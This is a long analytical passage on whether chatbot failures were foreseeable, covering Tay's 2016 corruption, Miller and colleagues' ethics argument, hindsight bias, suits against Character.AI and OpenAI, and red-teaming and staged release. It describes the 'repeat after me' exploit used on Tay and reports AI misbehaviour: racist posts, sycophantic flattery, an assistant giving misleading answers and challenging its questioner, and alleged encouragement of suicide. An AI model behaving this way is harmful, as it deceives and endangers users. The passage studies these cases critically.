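Microsoft put Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016 as an experiment in "conversational understanding". It aimed the bot at Americans aged 18 to 24 and gave it a profile picture of a young woman. Fortune (2016) explained that the more people Tay chatted with, the more it would learn about language from what they wrote.

Pranksters, many from the message boards 4chan and 8chan, set out to teach Microsoft's Twitter chatbot Tay the wrong things by starting offensive conversations with it. Tay repeated their remarks at first and later produced its own, according to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*. In less than 24 hours, Motherboard reported, Tay was posting messages that were racist, denied the Holocaust and expressed admiration for Hitler. Microsoft took the bot offline and announced that it was "making some adjustments".

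The best-known trick was to tell Tay "repeat after me", which made the bot post whatever the user typed next. PCWorld reported that many people believed Tay also added these phrases to its vocabulary, but Microsoft did not explain how the attack worked.

How foreseeable the failure was depends on whether Tay only echoed people or also learned from what it repeated. If it only echoed them, the fault was an ordinary one, a feature that let any stranger publish under Microsoft's name. A tester who spent ten minutes trying to make the bot say something vile would probably have found it. If Tay also learned, its behaviour that evening depended on thousands of conversations that had not yet happened when Microsoft tested it. eWeek described the bot moving from parroting to remarks of its own, which suggests that it did both.

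Peter Lee, a corporate vice president at Microsoft Research, apologised on 25 March. He wrote that the team had built in a lot of filtering, run extensive studies with diverse groups of users and stress-tested Tay under various conditions. He said the team had planned for various kinds of abuse but was guilty of "a critical oversight" when it came to the one that Tay's attackers used. Lee took full responsibility for failing to foresee the possibility, though he also blamed "a coordinated attack by a subset of people".

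On this account, Microsoft foresaw that users would abuse the chatbot but missed this particular kind of abuse. The account would be more convincing if Lee had said which abuses the company had prepared for. Motherboard's reporter was puzzled that Microsoft had missed this one, since Twitter was often a hub for abusive language and racist abuse is common.

Microsoft's experience in China helps explain the mistake. Its similar chatbot there, Xiaoice, had 40 million users, and that popularity encouraged the company to launch Tay. Lee wrote that Microsoft had wondered whether such a bot would be as captivating in a radically different culture. He also pointed out that Xiaoice had never faced the kind of abuse that Tay did.

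Forty million users is a very large sample, but they all came from one setting, where the state censors social networks and nobody had organised a campaign to corrupt the bot. Their conversations showed how a chatbot fares with people who enjoy talking to it. On Twitter, a small group of hostile users could decide the outcome, and the Chinese data included no information about such users. Microsoft knew the culture was different, because the experiment was meant to test the bot in a different culture, but it seems to have asked only whether people there would enjoy it too.

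### Ignorance as a fault

Computer ethicists took up the case the following year. Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky (2017), in *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming*, argue that Tay was no isolated programming error. They place it beside Google Photos, which in 2015 labelled pictures of Black people as "gorillas", and trace both failures to the nature of what they call learning software, meaning any software that changes its program in response to its interactions. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

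1. Software that learns from the public will behave in ways that its makers did not anticipate, because the program keeps changing after they have finished testing it.
2. The makers know that the software learns, so they should expect to be surprised, even if they cannot tell what the surprise will be.
3. Anyone who releases a product that is bound to surprise them has a duty to limit the harm beforehand.
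4. Ignorance of what the program would do is therefore no excuse for the harm it does.

Miller and colleagues' conclusion adapts the legal maxim that ignorance of the law is no excuse. Lee's apology offered Microsoft's surprise as a reason for leniency, but Miller and colleagues consider it proof that the company released Tay without a clear sense of how the bot might develop, which they call "ethically unacceptable and reckless".

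Many defenders of developers would accept the first premise. People who think that nobody can know a system's behaviour before release say much the same thing, and conclude that a company can only watch the system and correct problems as they appear. Miller and colleagues conclude that the company should have kept the system from the public for longer. The two sides therefore disagree about the third premise, which concerns duty rather than prediction.

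They support the third premise by citing the professional code of the Association for Computing Machinery, a society of computer scientists. The code requires members to evaluate systems thoroughly, including their possible risks. They also compare Tay with research on human subjects. Microsoft called Tay an experiment, and its subjects were members of the public who had not volunteered. A university's review board, which has to approve such research, would probably have objected to a bot with unpredictable responses.

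### Language models and Tay

Today's chatbots mostly fall outside the definition of learning software because a language model's weights stay the same while it talks to people, however much they abuse it. Miller and colleagues make the same distinction when they discuss a fatal crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, which they say is not learning software because it does not change in use.

Their reason for drawing the line applies only partly to language models. They write that ordinary software stops changing at release, and that some group of people understands the code well enough to connect an error to its cause. A language model also stops changing, but nobody, including its developer, understands its billions of weights that well. Miller and colleagues already made this complaint about neural networks in 2017, calling them "notoriously opaque" and hard to correct.

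Stability still matters, because the developer of a language model can test the same network that the public will use, with as many hostile conversations as its resources allow. Microsoft could not have tested Tay as it was in its final hours, because that version did not exist until users had shaped it. Being able to test in advance weakens the claim that surprise is inevitable and strengthens the simpler complaint that the developer could have looked for harmful behaviour and did not.

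A model's behaviour can also change while its weights stay fixed, because it responds to all the text it receives, including the conversation so far, search results and the operator's instructions. Strangers write much of that text. On xAI's account of the Grok affair, strangers on X set the bot's tone much as they had set Tay's, without any change to its weights. Unlike Microsoft in 2016, xAI could learn from what had happened to Tay, which was well known in the industry.

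Language models also learn from the public through users' ratings, as in the ChatGPT update of April 2025, though more slowly than Tay did. Unlike with Tay, employees have time to examine what the model has learned before they release it, so a company that fails to do so has a weaker excuse than Microsoft had.

### Hindsight

On 27 March 2016, four days after Tay's launch, a writer at the technology site The Loop commented in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016) on Microsoft's "seeming cluelessness" about how the experiment would end. He called the outcome entirely predictable. He may have been right, but he was writing after Tay had failed, when it is easy to say the failure was obvious.

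The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured how much knowing an outcome distorts people's judgement in a 1975 paper, *Hindsight ≠ Foresight*. Participants read a passage about the 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, then estimated how likely each of four outcomes had been. One group did not learn how the war ended. For the other groups, the passage also stated one of the outcomes as fact, whether or not it was true.

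| Outcome | Average estimate without knowing the ending | Average estimate by people told that this happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 34% | 57% |
| Gurkha victory | 21% | 38% |

People who were told how an event ended rated that ending far more likely than people who had the same evidence but weren't told, even when the ending was false. Fischhoff found in further experiments that they were largely unaware of the effect. Even when asked to answer as if they did not know the outcome, they overestimated what they would have predicted. They also overestimated what other people had been able to predict, and critics are making this kind of judgement when they assess what Microsoft could have foreseen.

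Hindsight bias is a reason to doubt that the harm was obvious in advance, but it excuses the company less than it might seem, because developers have to guard against some harms that will probably never happen. Suppose a careful observer would have given Tay a one-in-three chance of turning racist, and critics later remember the chance as nearly two in three. The critics overstate the risk, but one in three was already far too high for a launch without stronger safeguards.

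Miller and colleagues can answer the charge of hindsight better than most critics, because they published their warnings before Tay appeared on Twitter in 2016. In 2008 they wrote that not knowing how an artificial agent will behave does not free its designers, buyers or trainers from responsibility, and that the ignorance "is itself an ethical lapse". In 2011 they objected to agents that modify their own programs, and said they would prefer such agents to be "boringly predictable".

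But the warnings cover every program that learns, so they were almost certain to fit some scandal eventually, and Miller and colleagues do not count the learning programs that caused no trouble. Neither passage mentions racism, Twitter or users who corrupt a bot for fun. The passages show that someone had foreseen a broad type of failure, but not that Microsoft's engineers could have foreseen this one. The 2017 paper concedes that it is unclear whether anyone on the team knew of the weakness before release.

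Dated warnings about language models, some much more specific, are better evidence of what today's developers could have known. Miller and colleagues also gave a narrower warning in 2015, when they wrote that people "enchanted" by deceptive machines would probably make bad decisions as a result, and predicted legal problems as such machines became more human-like. In Tay's case, they complained that the profile picture appeared beside every tweet, while users had to make an effort to find the text saying that Tay was a bot. The 2015 warning resembles the lawsuits of the 2020s more closely than anything they wrote about learning.

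### What to do about unknown surprises

Engineers cannot work out which test to write from the maxim "expect to be surprised". A developer who has already tested for racism, threats and bad medical advice can conclude from it only that something is still missing, and could conclude the same after a hundred more tests.

It is more useful as advice about the conditions of a release, because some precautions work whatever the surprise turns out to be. Miller and colleagues recommend four:

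- Developers should control what the software learns from at first, using volunteers and regulated conversations.
- Governments should create something like review boards for learning software that deals with the public.
- Developers should be open about what they do not know about their systems.
- Developers should test longer, filter more and wait longer before a release than they would with ordinary software.

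They add that Microsoft's staff should have monitored Tay closely during its first day, when the company expected to learn most. With proper monitoring, they argue, the public would have seen none of the offensive posts, and the attackers would never have known that they had succeeded. Employees would have had to check posts before they appeared, which is feasible for a small trial but not for a chatbot that holds millions of private conversations. The developer of such a chatbot has to rely on automatic filters, which can fail in other ways.

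Some of their other advice would mean giving up the product. They praise Candid, a social network whose learning software scored users' posts and held back the worst ones, because the public never saw anything the software itself wrote. A chatbot can't follow that example, because it has to show people what it writes. Their wish for boring predictability would also have ruled out every language model on the market.

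The paper also gives no measure of when a developer has done enough testing. "More testing" could mean a week or ten years. Without a standard, any surprise can serve as proof of carelessness, and the developer is at fault for every bad outcome regardless of its efforts. There are respectable reasons to make companies pay on those terms, but then the claim that they should have known is unnecessary. Courts have had to separate negligence from liability without fault because they attach different consequences to each.

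### Foreseeability in court

People who sue over a chatbot in the United States can bring several kinds of claim, with different requirements about the company's foresight. To prove negligence, the claimant must show that the company owed a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable company would have, and thereby caused the harm. A duty arises when an action creates a generalised and foreseeable risk of harm to others, as the blog AI Laws explains in its account of a Florida case.

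Strict product liability depends on the product rather than the maker's conduct, so the claimant has to show that a defect caused the harm, but not that the maker knew about it. Foresight often still matters, because many courts call a design defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced its foreseeable risks. Other courts ask whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect.

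| Claim | What it requires of the company's foresight |
|---|---|
| Strict product liability | No knowledge of the defect, though some courts consider which risks were foreseeable |
| Negligence | A risk that a reasonable company would have foreseen |
| Aiding and abetting | Actual knowledge of another party's wrongdoing |

The last two rows reflect the difference between a failure that developers could have foreseen and one that they did foresee. Legal duty generally depends on whether the kind of harm was foreseeable, and a company does not escape it merely because it could not have predicted the exact sequence of events. This favours the critics, whose case is usually stronger for types of failure than for specific incidents.

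### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Megan Garcia filed the first wrongful-death suit against an AI chatbot company in October 2024, according to *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a page by Tech Justice Law, which represents her. Her son, Sewell Setzer III, was 14 when he began using Character.AI, an app for talking to invented or famous characters. He became attached to a character based on *Game of Thrones*, withdrew from his family and died by suicide in February 2024.

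Garcia sued the company, its two founders and Google. She alleged that the app was defective because its design led users to treat the characters as people. The characters stuttered to seem nervous and displayed a typing signal before they replied, and many insisted they were real. At the time, the app was rated suitable for children aged 12 and over.

Garcia's evidence of foresight went back to 2021, when Character.AI's founders still worked at Google and wanted to release LaMDA, a language model they had developed there. Google refused, citing its safety and fairness policies. Some employees had worried that users would "ascribe too much meaning to the text", a phrase from a research paper of that year. The founders left in November 2021 and launched Character.AI about a year later. Garcia alleged that they formed the company to get around Google's safety rules, and that Google later supplied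 the computing power.

In May 2025, a judge in the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida allowed most of *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025) to proceed. Under the order, Google could be liable for aiding and abetting only if it knew that Character Technologies was distributing a defective product. Recklessness in not knowing would not be enough. The judge found that the alleged internal reports on LaMDA's dangers, if real, could support the inference that Google knew.

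The judge held on the negligence claim that the companies had "created a foreseeable risk of harm" by releasing the app, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. The law firm Winston & Strawn noted that the judge also treated the app as a product, as long as the alleged defect lay in its design and not in the ideas the characters expressed. The companies had argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred the whole case, but the judge was not prepared to hold at that stage that a language model's output is speech.

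This was a ruling on a motion to dismiss, so the judge had to assume that Garcia's factual claims were true. It establishes that a court can regard this kind of harm as foreseeable, but not that the companies foresaw it. Eric Goldman's blog post *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* raises the possibility that early victories like this offer "false hope" about how such litigation will end.

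If the allegations are accurate, though, they are stronger evidence than anything in the argument over Tay. Google's refusal came before the harm, so hindsight cannot have influenced it, and it came from people who had inside knowledge of the technology. The employees were also worried about the same feature that Garcia later called a defect. They did not predict that a teenager would die, but a duty of care does not require such a precise prediction.

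The family reached a mediated settlement, according to KFBK News Radio's *Character.AI Files For Bankruptcy, Disney To Buy Assets For $20 Million* (2026), so no jury tested this evidence. Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* that the company filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, after several lawsuits over the deaths of minors and serious revenue problems.

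### Raine v. OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI on 26 August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They alleged that ChatGPT had isolated him from his family and become his "suicide coach", according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). Their claims include negligence and strict product liability. For strict liability, they argue that ChatGPT failed to perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect, and they can win that claim without proving what OpenAI knew.

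OpenAI answered in November 2025 that Adam's misuse of ChatGPT had caused his actions, as Kang (2025) reported in *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide*. The company also said that he had significant risk factors before he used ChatGPT, and that the chatbot had urged him more than 100 times to seek help from people he trusted or crisis services. *Can a Company Be Liable for Wrongful Death*, a law firm's summary of the case, describes both arguments.

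These arguments are mainly about causation, and they make it harder for OpenAI to argue that it could not have foreseen the danger. A product offers crisis advice because somebody at the company expected people in crisis to use it. If ChatGPT gave Adam that advice over 100 times, his family can reply that the software repeatedly detected a user in danger and the conversations continued. OpenAI can answer that it took the precaution a reasonable company would take. Conceding that the danger was foreseeable would not settle whether that precaution was enough, which is a question about care.

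No trial has decided *Raine*. On 3 February 2026 a judge of the Superior Court of California coordinated it with similar suits as *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). The order covered twelve cases in which claimants say ChatGPT reinforced delusions or endorsed suicidal thoughts, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026).

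The family of Amaurie Lacey, a 17-year-old whose case is in the same group, makes the boldest claim about foresight. They call his death the "foreseeable consequence" of a deliberate decision to cut safety testing short (Ortutay, 2025, *He was 17 and asked ChatGPT for help*). To prove this, they need evidence of what people at OpenAI decided and why, which is harder to get than evidence that the product was dangerous.

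### The suits in late 2026

The litigation has grown quickly. At a hearing in July 2026, claimants' lawyers said the number of suits could soon double from about two dozen to 50 or more (Swift, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026). That April, a federal judge had refused to dismiss or pause a suit over ChatGPT's alleged role in two deaths (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026).

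Lawyers disagree about how much foreseeability will matter. One commentator, in National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026), thinks "We couldn't have known" no longer works as a defence. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), an article from the University of Minnesota's law school, predicts that negligence claims will depend on causation instead, and says it is unclear whether strict liability covers language models.

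OpenAI still uses the defence in cases where one person has harmed another. A woman sued the company in Florida, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman who attacked Florida State University in April 2025. OpenAI replied that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. OpenAI could have been unaware of his plans even if it knew that some violent people would use its product. The court has to decide how specific a company's knowledge must be before it has a legal duty to act.

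State governments have brought claims that depend less on whether OpenAI could have predicted harm. On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of eight states sued the company, mainly for telling the public that its products were safe when they were harmful (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Florida had brought a similar suit in June. The states say that OpenAI knew of the dangers, because whistleblowers and other insiders had made them plain, but kept releasing models without enough safety testing. They also say that it deliberately used some models' flattery to keep users engaged.

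Four more individuals or families sued on the same day in San Francisco, among them the family of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* reported that on 1 December the families were still finding out whether OpenAI could be held legally responsible. If any of the cases reaches a jury, the jurors will judge OpenAI's foresight already knowing that someone died, and Fischhoff's results suggest that telling them to ignore this will not help much. Emails and test results from before the release would be a better safeguard, because they record what OpenAI's staff expected at the time.

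## The case that behaviour cannot be known before release

Some records of what developers expected are already public, and many of those expectations were wrong. People who defend the developers argue that a chatbot can misbehave without any leap in its abilities or any carelessness by its makers, because it answers whatever people type, and people type things that nobody at the company had thought of. Nobody can list the uses and misuses of a program that will discuss anything, as a manufacturer mostly can for a toaster.

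### Smooth averages and surprising details

The technical basis for this view is older than ChatGPT. In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) argue that developers are very good at predicting a large model's overall quality but bad at predicting its specific behaviour.

Overall quality here means loss, the model's average error at predicting text. As developers add data, computing power and parameters in the right proportions, the loss falls along a regular curve known as a scaling law. For any one of these ingredients, provided the others are not in short supply, the curve has roughly the form

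$$L(x) = \left(\frac{x_0}{x}\right)^{\alpha},$$

where *x* is the amount of the ingredient, and *x*₀ and *α* are constants that researchers fit to the results of earlier models. If *α* were 0.1, a tenfold increase would cut the loss by about 21%, and the next tenfold increase would cut it by 21% again. A company can therefore estimate what a bigger model will cost and roughly how good it will be before paying for it.

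The estimate says little about what the model will do with a given request, because the loss is an average over every kind of text:

$$L = q_1L_1 + q_2L_2 + \dots + q_nL_n.$$

Each *q* is the share of one kind of text, and each *L* on the right is the model's loss on it. Suppose one kind makes up a millionth of the text, and the loss on it drops from 5 to 1. The model has learned something new, but its overall loss has fallen by only 0.000004, too little to notice on a graph. Ganguli and colleagues compare this to the weather, where seasonal averages are easier to predict than single days.

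GPT-3's sudden improvement at addition is one of their examples of abilities that appeared abruptly. They give two others:

- On a broad exam where guessing scores 25%, every version of DeepMind's Gopher with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored under 30%. The full model, with 280 billion, scored 60%.
- Google's program-writing models went from solving a problem with 6% of their attempts to 13% when their size roughly doubled, after barely improving over the previous hundredfold increase.

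Schaeffer and colleagues later argued that harsh scoring produces many such jumps. But the case for unpredictability at release hardly depends on whether they are right. Sudden jumps make it hard to plan for a model that does not exist yet, but a developer deciding whether to release a model has already trained it and can test its arithmetic.

A finished model may also have abilities that nobody knows about until someone enters the right prompt. The makers of the game *AI Dungeon* fine-tuned GPT-3 for fantasy role-play, but players found ways to make it discuss any subject they liked, which in effect gave them general access to GPT-3.

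Ganguli and colleagues also ran their own experiment, in which language models predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend. They think nobody should use a language model for this, and chose the task because the harm would be obvious. They used records of more than 7,000 defendants from Broward County, Florida, which the news organisation ProPublica had collected to investigate COMPAS, a commercial program that scores the risk of reoffending. They gave models of increasing size the same short descriptions of defendants that an earlier study had given to people.

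The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was right 63% of the time, close to the 66% for COMPAS. Its errors were also racially biased. It was 1.5 times as likely to wrongly predict reoffending for Black defendants as for white defendants when the description left out race, and 2.21 times as likely when the description included it. The ratio for COMPAS was 1.92.

Nobody had built these models to assess defendants, and Ganguli and colleagues suspect that large models have many other undiscovered skills of this kind. But they found this one by thinking of an objectionable use and testing for it, so their experiment is also an example of a harm that people can discover before release.

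A developer can anticipate a question and still be surprised by the answer. When researchers asked an AI assistant to say something offensive, it instead listed offences by other AI systems, including Tay and IBM's Watson, and got the details wrong. When asked whether it was sure, it gave misleading answers and challenged the questioner's authority. However, the toxicity of the models' text, meaning how rude, disrespectful or unreasonable it was, rose smoothly with model size, so a developer could have predicted that larger models would need more work to reduce toxicity.

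### What follows for releases

Ganguli and colleagues do not recommend releasing a model to find out what it does, but they expect companies to release models anyway, because the returns on a bigger model are fairly predictable, a famous one brings prestige, and there are no agreed standards for safe release. "We are, in a sense, building the plane as it is taking off," they write. They list Tay as a system that its makers deployed before scrutinising it properly.

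Most of the paper's advice is about finding harms earlier. Developers should employ "red teams", people who attack a system to find its weaknesses, and have them hold long conversations with a model as well as run fixed sets of questions. They should plan in advance how to update the model in response to what the red teams find, and could offer prizes to outsiders who find repeatable ways to break it. Researchers should build tests designed to find unknown abilities instead of measuring familiar ones. The paper also suggests giving outsiders some power over release decisions, for example by electing representatives of civil society to a company's board.

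Even a diligent red team has a problem with numbers. If a harmful reply occurs in a fraction *p* of conversations, the chance that *n* test conversations all miss it is

$$P(\text{miss}) = (1-p)^n.$$

Suppose a harmful failure occurs once in 100,000 conversations and the company runs 10,000 test conversations before release. The company has about a 90% chance of missing the failure entirely. It would need roughly 300,000 test conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. After release, at a million conversations a day, the failure would happen about ten times daily.

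The calculation assumes that test conversations are a random sample of real ones. A tester who tries to provoke harmful behaviour will find more of it than the calculation predicts, while one who talks to the chatbot in a way the public never would may find much less. OpenAI had the second problem with standard academic tests, according to its *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), a review of nearly two years of outside access to its models. Some tests used multiple-choice questions, although customers wanted the models to write. Others used requests phrased in ways that real users seldom phrased them, or measured something as narrow as gender bias about occupations.

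### The developers' version

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, put the argument more simply at the launch of the new Bing in February 2023. He told a CNBC interviewer that it was "important not to be in a lab" and said, "You have to get these things out safely." He added that developers should think about safety while they build a model, not afterwards. Fortt published a transcript of the interview in *Microsoft's Satya Nadella on Why the AI Push is His Most Important Work*.

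Nadella was answering Fortt's question about whether the company with the most users would learn fastest and pull ahead of its competitors. The same user feedback can improve a product and reveal its dangers, so he may have been sincere about both. But a company that benefits from releasing early has a reason to believe that early release is also the responsible choice.

After Bing Chat told the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose that it loved him, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, told Roose, "These are things that would be impossible to discover in the lab" (Mollman, 2023, *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’*). Taken literally, this is hard to believe. Microsoft soon explained that very long chats could confuse the model, and an employee can have such a chat in a lab. It would have been more plausible to say that nobody there was likely to think of trying it.

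Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, told Kahn (2023), in *The inside story of ChatGPT*, that a developer could discover how people wanted to use and misuse its products only by shipping them. OpenAI's goal was artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the range of a human mind, and she said, "You cannot build AGI by just staying in the lab." In TIME's *The Creator of ChatGPT Thinks AI Should Be Regulated* (2023), she said that opening a system to people of many backgrounds was certain to produce surprises, good and bad.

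Correcting a fault can also have unexpected effects. In an interview published by SecurityWeek, Murati described changing the ratio of women to men in a set of training images to reduce one bias. The change introduced another bias because many of the images were sexual, so the team had to adjust the set again. If she is right, developers face the same uncertainty with every update, and fixing a fault in one version does not guarantee how the next will behave.

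### What developers expected and what happened

Developers' claims about surprise are easier to judge against particular cases. In the four below, the makers were wrong about different things.

| Case | What the makers expected | What happened | What they misjudged |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELIZA, 1960s | People would see how shallow its conversation was | Some confided in it | Users |
| Misuse of GPT-3 | Political disinformation above all | Spam, racist role-play and much else | Users |
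| Everyday use of GPT-3 | No great interest in programming | Writing code became one of its most popular uses | The model |
| ChatGPT's launch | A modest following | A million users in five days | Scale |

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote ELIZA in the mid-1960s. Its best-known script imitated a psychotherapist by picking out keywords and turning the user's own sentences into questions. Some psychiatrists thought that programs like it could eventually treat patients. In his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, Weizenbaum recalled that his secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months and surely knew what it was, asked him to leave the room after a few exchanges with it. He had not realised that such brief contact with a simple program could cause delusional thinking in ordinary people.

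Weizenbaum knew exactly how ELIZA worked but misjudged how people would respond to it, so studying the code more closely would not have helped him. This is good evidence that a developer can understand a program and still fail to foresee its effects. It is weak evidence that wide release is needed to discover them, since one secretary at one terminal was enough. ELIZA also makes later surprises of the same kind harder to excuse. Microsoft did not expect so many people to chat with Bing for entertainment, and OpenAI remarked in 2025 on how many had begun asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, but people had confided in ELIZA, a far cruder program, six decades earlier.

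OpenAI at first worried mainly that GPT-3 would be used for influence operations, which are covert campaigns to sway public opinion. It opened the model to outside developers in June 2020 and designed its rules and monitoring largely around misleading political content. Past campaigns had relied on people writing long articles, so the company limited how much text the model could produce at once.

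OpenAI went on to stop hundreds of people or groups who were trying to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes, including promoting dubious medical products and acting out racist fantasies. The company says it had failed to anticipate some kinds of misuse and had underestimated how common others would be. A trial with longer texts found that the length limit had little effect on how often users broke the rules. OpenAI came to suspect that short posts, which could amplify misleading material, were the greater danger.

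Murati later told Kahn that the fear of disinformation had proved unfounded and that advertising spam was the most common malicious use. That claim goes further than the evidence, because OpenAI could count only the misuse it detected, and a spammer who sends out thousands of similar advertisements is easier to catch than a careful propagandist. The company had misjudged which misuse would be common, but it could have known before release that a program that writes fluent prose can write advertisements.

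GPT-3's popularity with programmers is better evidence for the defenders. Murati said OpenAI had no idea that writing software would be one of the model's most popular uses until people started doing it. The company had underestimated its own model. The surprise was pleasant, but an unknown ability could equally have been harmful.

OpenAI had also misjudged its own plans. It first saw GPT-3 as an internal research tool, not a product, so it removed toxic text from the training data less aggressively than it might have. A company can correct that sort of mistake without millions of users, by checking its old assumptions when it decides to sell the model.

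### The launch of ChatGPT

The best-documented misjudgement was about how many people would use ChatGPT. Kahn reported that early testers were lukewarm because they did not know what to talk to it about. OpenAI tried building specialist chatbots for professionals instead, but lacked the right data. It then went back to the general version and released it on 30 November 2022, almost as a last resort. Greg Brockman, the company's president, admitted that he had not been sure it would work.

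Some OpenAI employees bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000, according to a passage from *The Atlantic* that Willison (2023) quoted. ChatGPT reached a million users in five days. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, said he would have expected "one order of magnitude less of everything".

The guesses were low partly because employees were used to a better model. Murati told Robison and Lev-Ram (2023), in *Who is Mira Murati?*, that staff were not very impressed with ChatGPT because they had already been using its more powerful successor, GPT-4. According to Business Insider, Brockman wrote that the team expected the real excitement to come with GPT-4's release. Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy at OpenAI, gave a similar explanation in an oral history quoted by Willison (2025): "We work on these models so much, we forget how surprising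 they can be".

They all understood what ChatGPT could do but misjudged how it would look to people who had never seen anything like it, and their expertise made this harder to predict. The error matters for safety because a fault that would appear once a month among 10,000 users can appear several times a day among a million. Murati said the company had prepared for a significant launch, but that its preparations became "completely irrelevant" within a few hours.

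Most of these mistakes were about people, and the program did not threaten anyone or take up an extremist cause of its own accord in any of the four cases. The cases are therefore much stronger evidence that a chatbot's uses are hard to foresee than that its behaviour is. An unexpected use can bring out unexpected behaviour, for example when somebody talks to a search engine for two hours about its feelings. But a developer can test how the model behaves in long personal conversations without being able to predict why people will have them.

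### Testing on the public

If a company can learn about a chatbot's dangers only from its users, some users will be harmed in the process. Kahn reports that critics compare OpenAI's approach to handing out loaded guns to find out whether people will shoot one another. The comparison is unfair because most people use the product harmlessly, but the difficulty is real. Miller and colleagues had also raised it when they compared Tay to an experiment on people who had not volunteered.

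In medical research, consent counts only if the researchers have explained the risks. Defenders can say that a chatbot's users volunteered by opening an account and accepting its terms, but a developer who says that nobody can know the risks before release cannot explain them to the first users. The developer can warn them that the system is experimental and may behave badly. That warning is honest, but it does not help a lonely teenager decide how much to trust the chatbot.

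ChatGPT's release also affected people who never opened an account. Within two months of the launch, Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, had to ban answers written with ChatGPT because plausible but wrong ones were overwhelming the site. Unpaid volunteers did the cleanup. School districts in New York City, Baltimore and Los Angeles blocked ChatGPT on their networks.

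Critics also object that developers already knew about some of the harms. Ganguli and colleagues distinguish harms that emerge only after release from problems that developers already know about and can't reliably fix, such as racist and sexist remarks and invented facts. OpenAI advises companies that deploy language models to document known weaknesses, because even the best precautions sometimes leave a risk of unintended harm. That is probably true, but a company that releases a model with a weakness it has already documented is accepting a risk, and can't honestly say that nobody could have known.

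Learning from a release also requires someone to monitor it. According to the *Atlantic* passage that Willison quoted, ChatGPT's launch was so quiet that many OpenAI employees, including some who worked on safety, did not realise it had happened. Others may have been monitoring it closely, but this was a strange way to begin an experiment justified by what the company would learn.

### The defenders' reply

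Murati answers that keeping AI in the laboratory also has risks. She told Kahn that OpenAI wanted to "minimize the shock impact on society" of powerful technology, and that the disruption would be worse if people had no earlier experience with it. On this argument, schools that dealt with ChatGPT in 2022 were better prepared for the much stronger systems that followed. This is a reasonable argument for introducing AI to the public gradually, but it doesn't show that any particular product was ready.

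Iterative deployment can also begin with a limited release. OpenAI first offered both GPT-3 and InstructGPT, a version trained to follow instructions, in private trials with small groups. It reviewed customers' planned uses, limited how much text they could generate and tried riskier features with a few of them first. It ended the waiting list only once it was more confident that it could detect misuse. The company says that its approach may not suit every AI system, and that some models will benefit more than others from study before release.

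Releasing a chatbot in small stages limits the damage from a rare failure. Suppose again that a harmful reply occurs once in 100,000 conversations, and that the company needs three days to respond after it first sees one. At a million conversations a day, about 30 people will have received the reply by then. At 10,000 conversations a day, the first case will take ten days to appear on average, but only about 1.3 people on average will have received the reply by the time the company responds.

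This works only if somebody notices the first case. A racist post on a social network usually attracts attention within minutes, but the developer may never learn of a delusion that grows over weeks of private conversation. The developer also has to measure the right thing. OpenAI tried its sycophantic GPT-4o update on a small share of users before releasing it to everyone, and found the results reassuring because those users liked the flattery.

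A small test group can also differ from the public. ChatGPT's early testers were lukewarm, which gave OpenAI no indication of how high demand would be, and Microsoft's experience with Xiaoice's 40 million users in China had not prepared it for users on Twitter. Staged release therefore works better for rare failures than for new kinds of user. To prepare for new kinds of user, the developer has to choose later groups deliberately, including people who will try to break the system and people who may become attached to it.

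Competition makes it hard to keep releasing systems in slow stages. A former OpenAI employee told Kahn that the company quickly dropped its limits on access to DALL-E 2, its image generator, once rivals launched similar products. OpenAI said it had widened access only after careful testing gave it confidence in its safety systems. Google had held back its chatbot LaMDA because it feared damage to its reputation, but after ChatGPT's success it reportedly planned to "recalibrate" how much risk it would take. Murati told Robison and Lev-Ram that the danger of competition was "a race to the bottom on safety".

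Microsoft also released the new Bing in stages. Fortune (2023) reported that it opened with a waiting list, though Nadella was impatient for a wide release. The company had been testing earlier versions of the chat feature, called Sydney, in India since late 2020. In November 2022, more than two months before Roose's conversation, a user there complained on Microsoft's support forum that Sydney had replied "you are irrelevant and doomed". The Microsoft representative who answered apparently did not understand the complaint. Mollman could not confirm that Sydney's replies were authentic, but they resembled what Bing Chat's users saw in February. If the replies were authentic, a small trial had already found the behaviour that Scott thought could never be found in a laboratory.

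## Bing Chat: a stronger model, missing training or ignored warnings?

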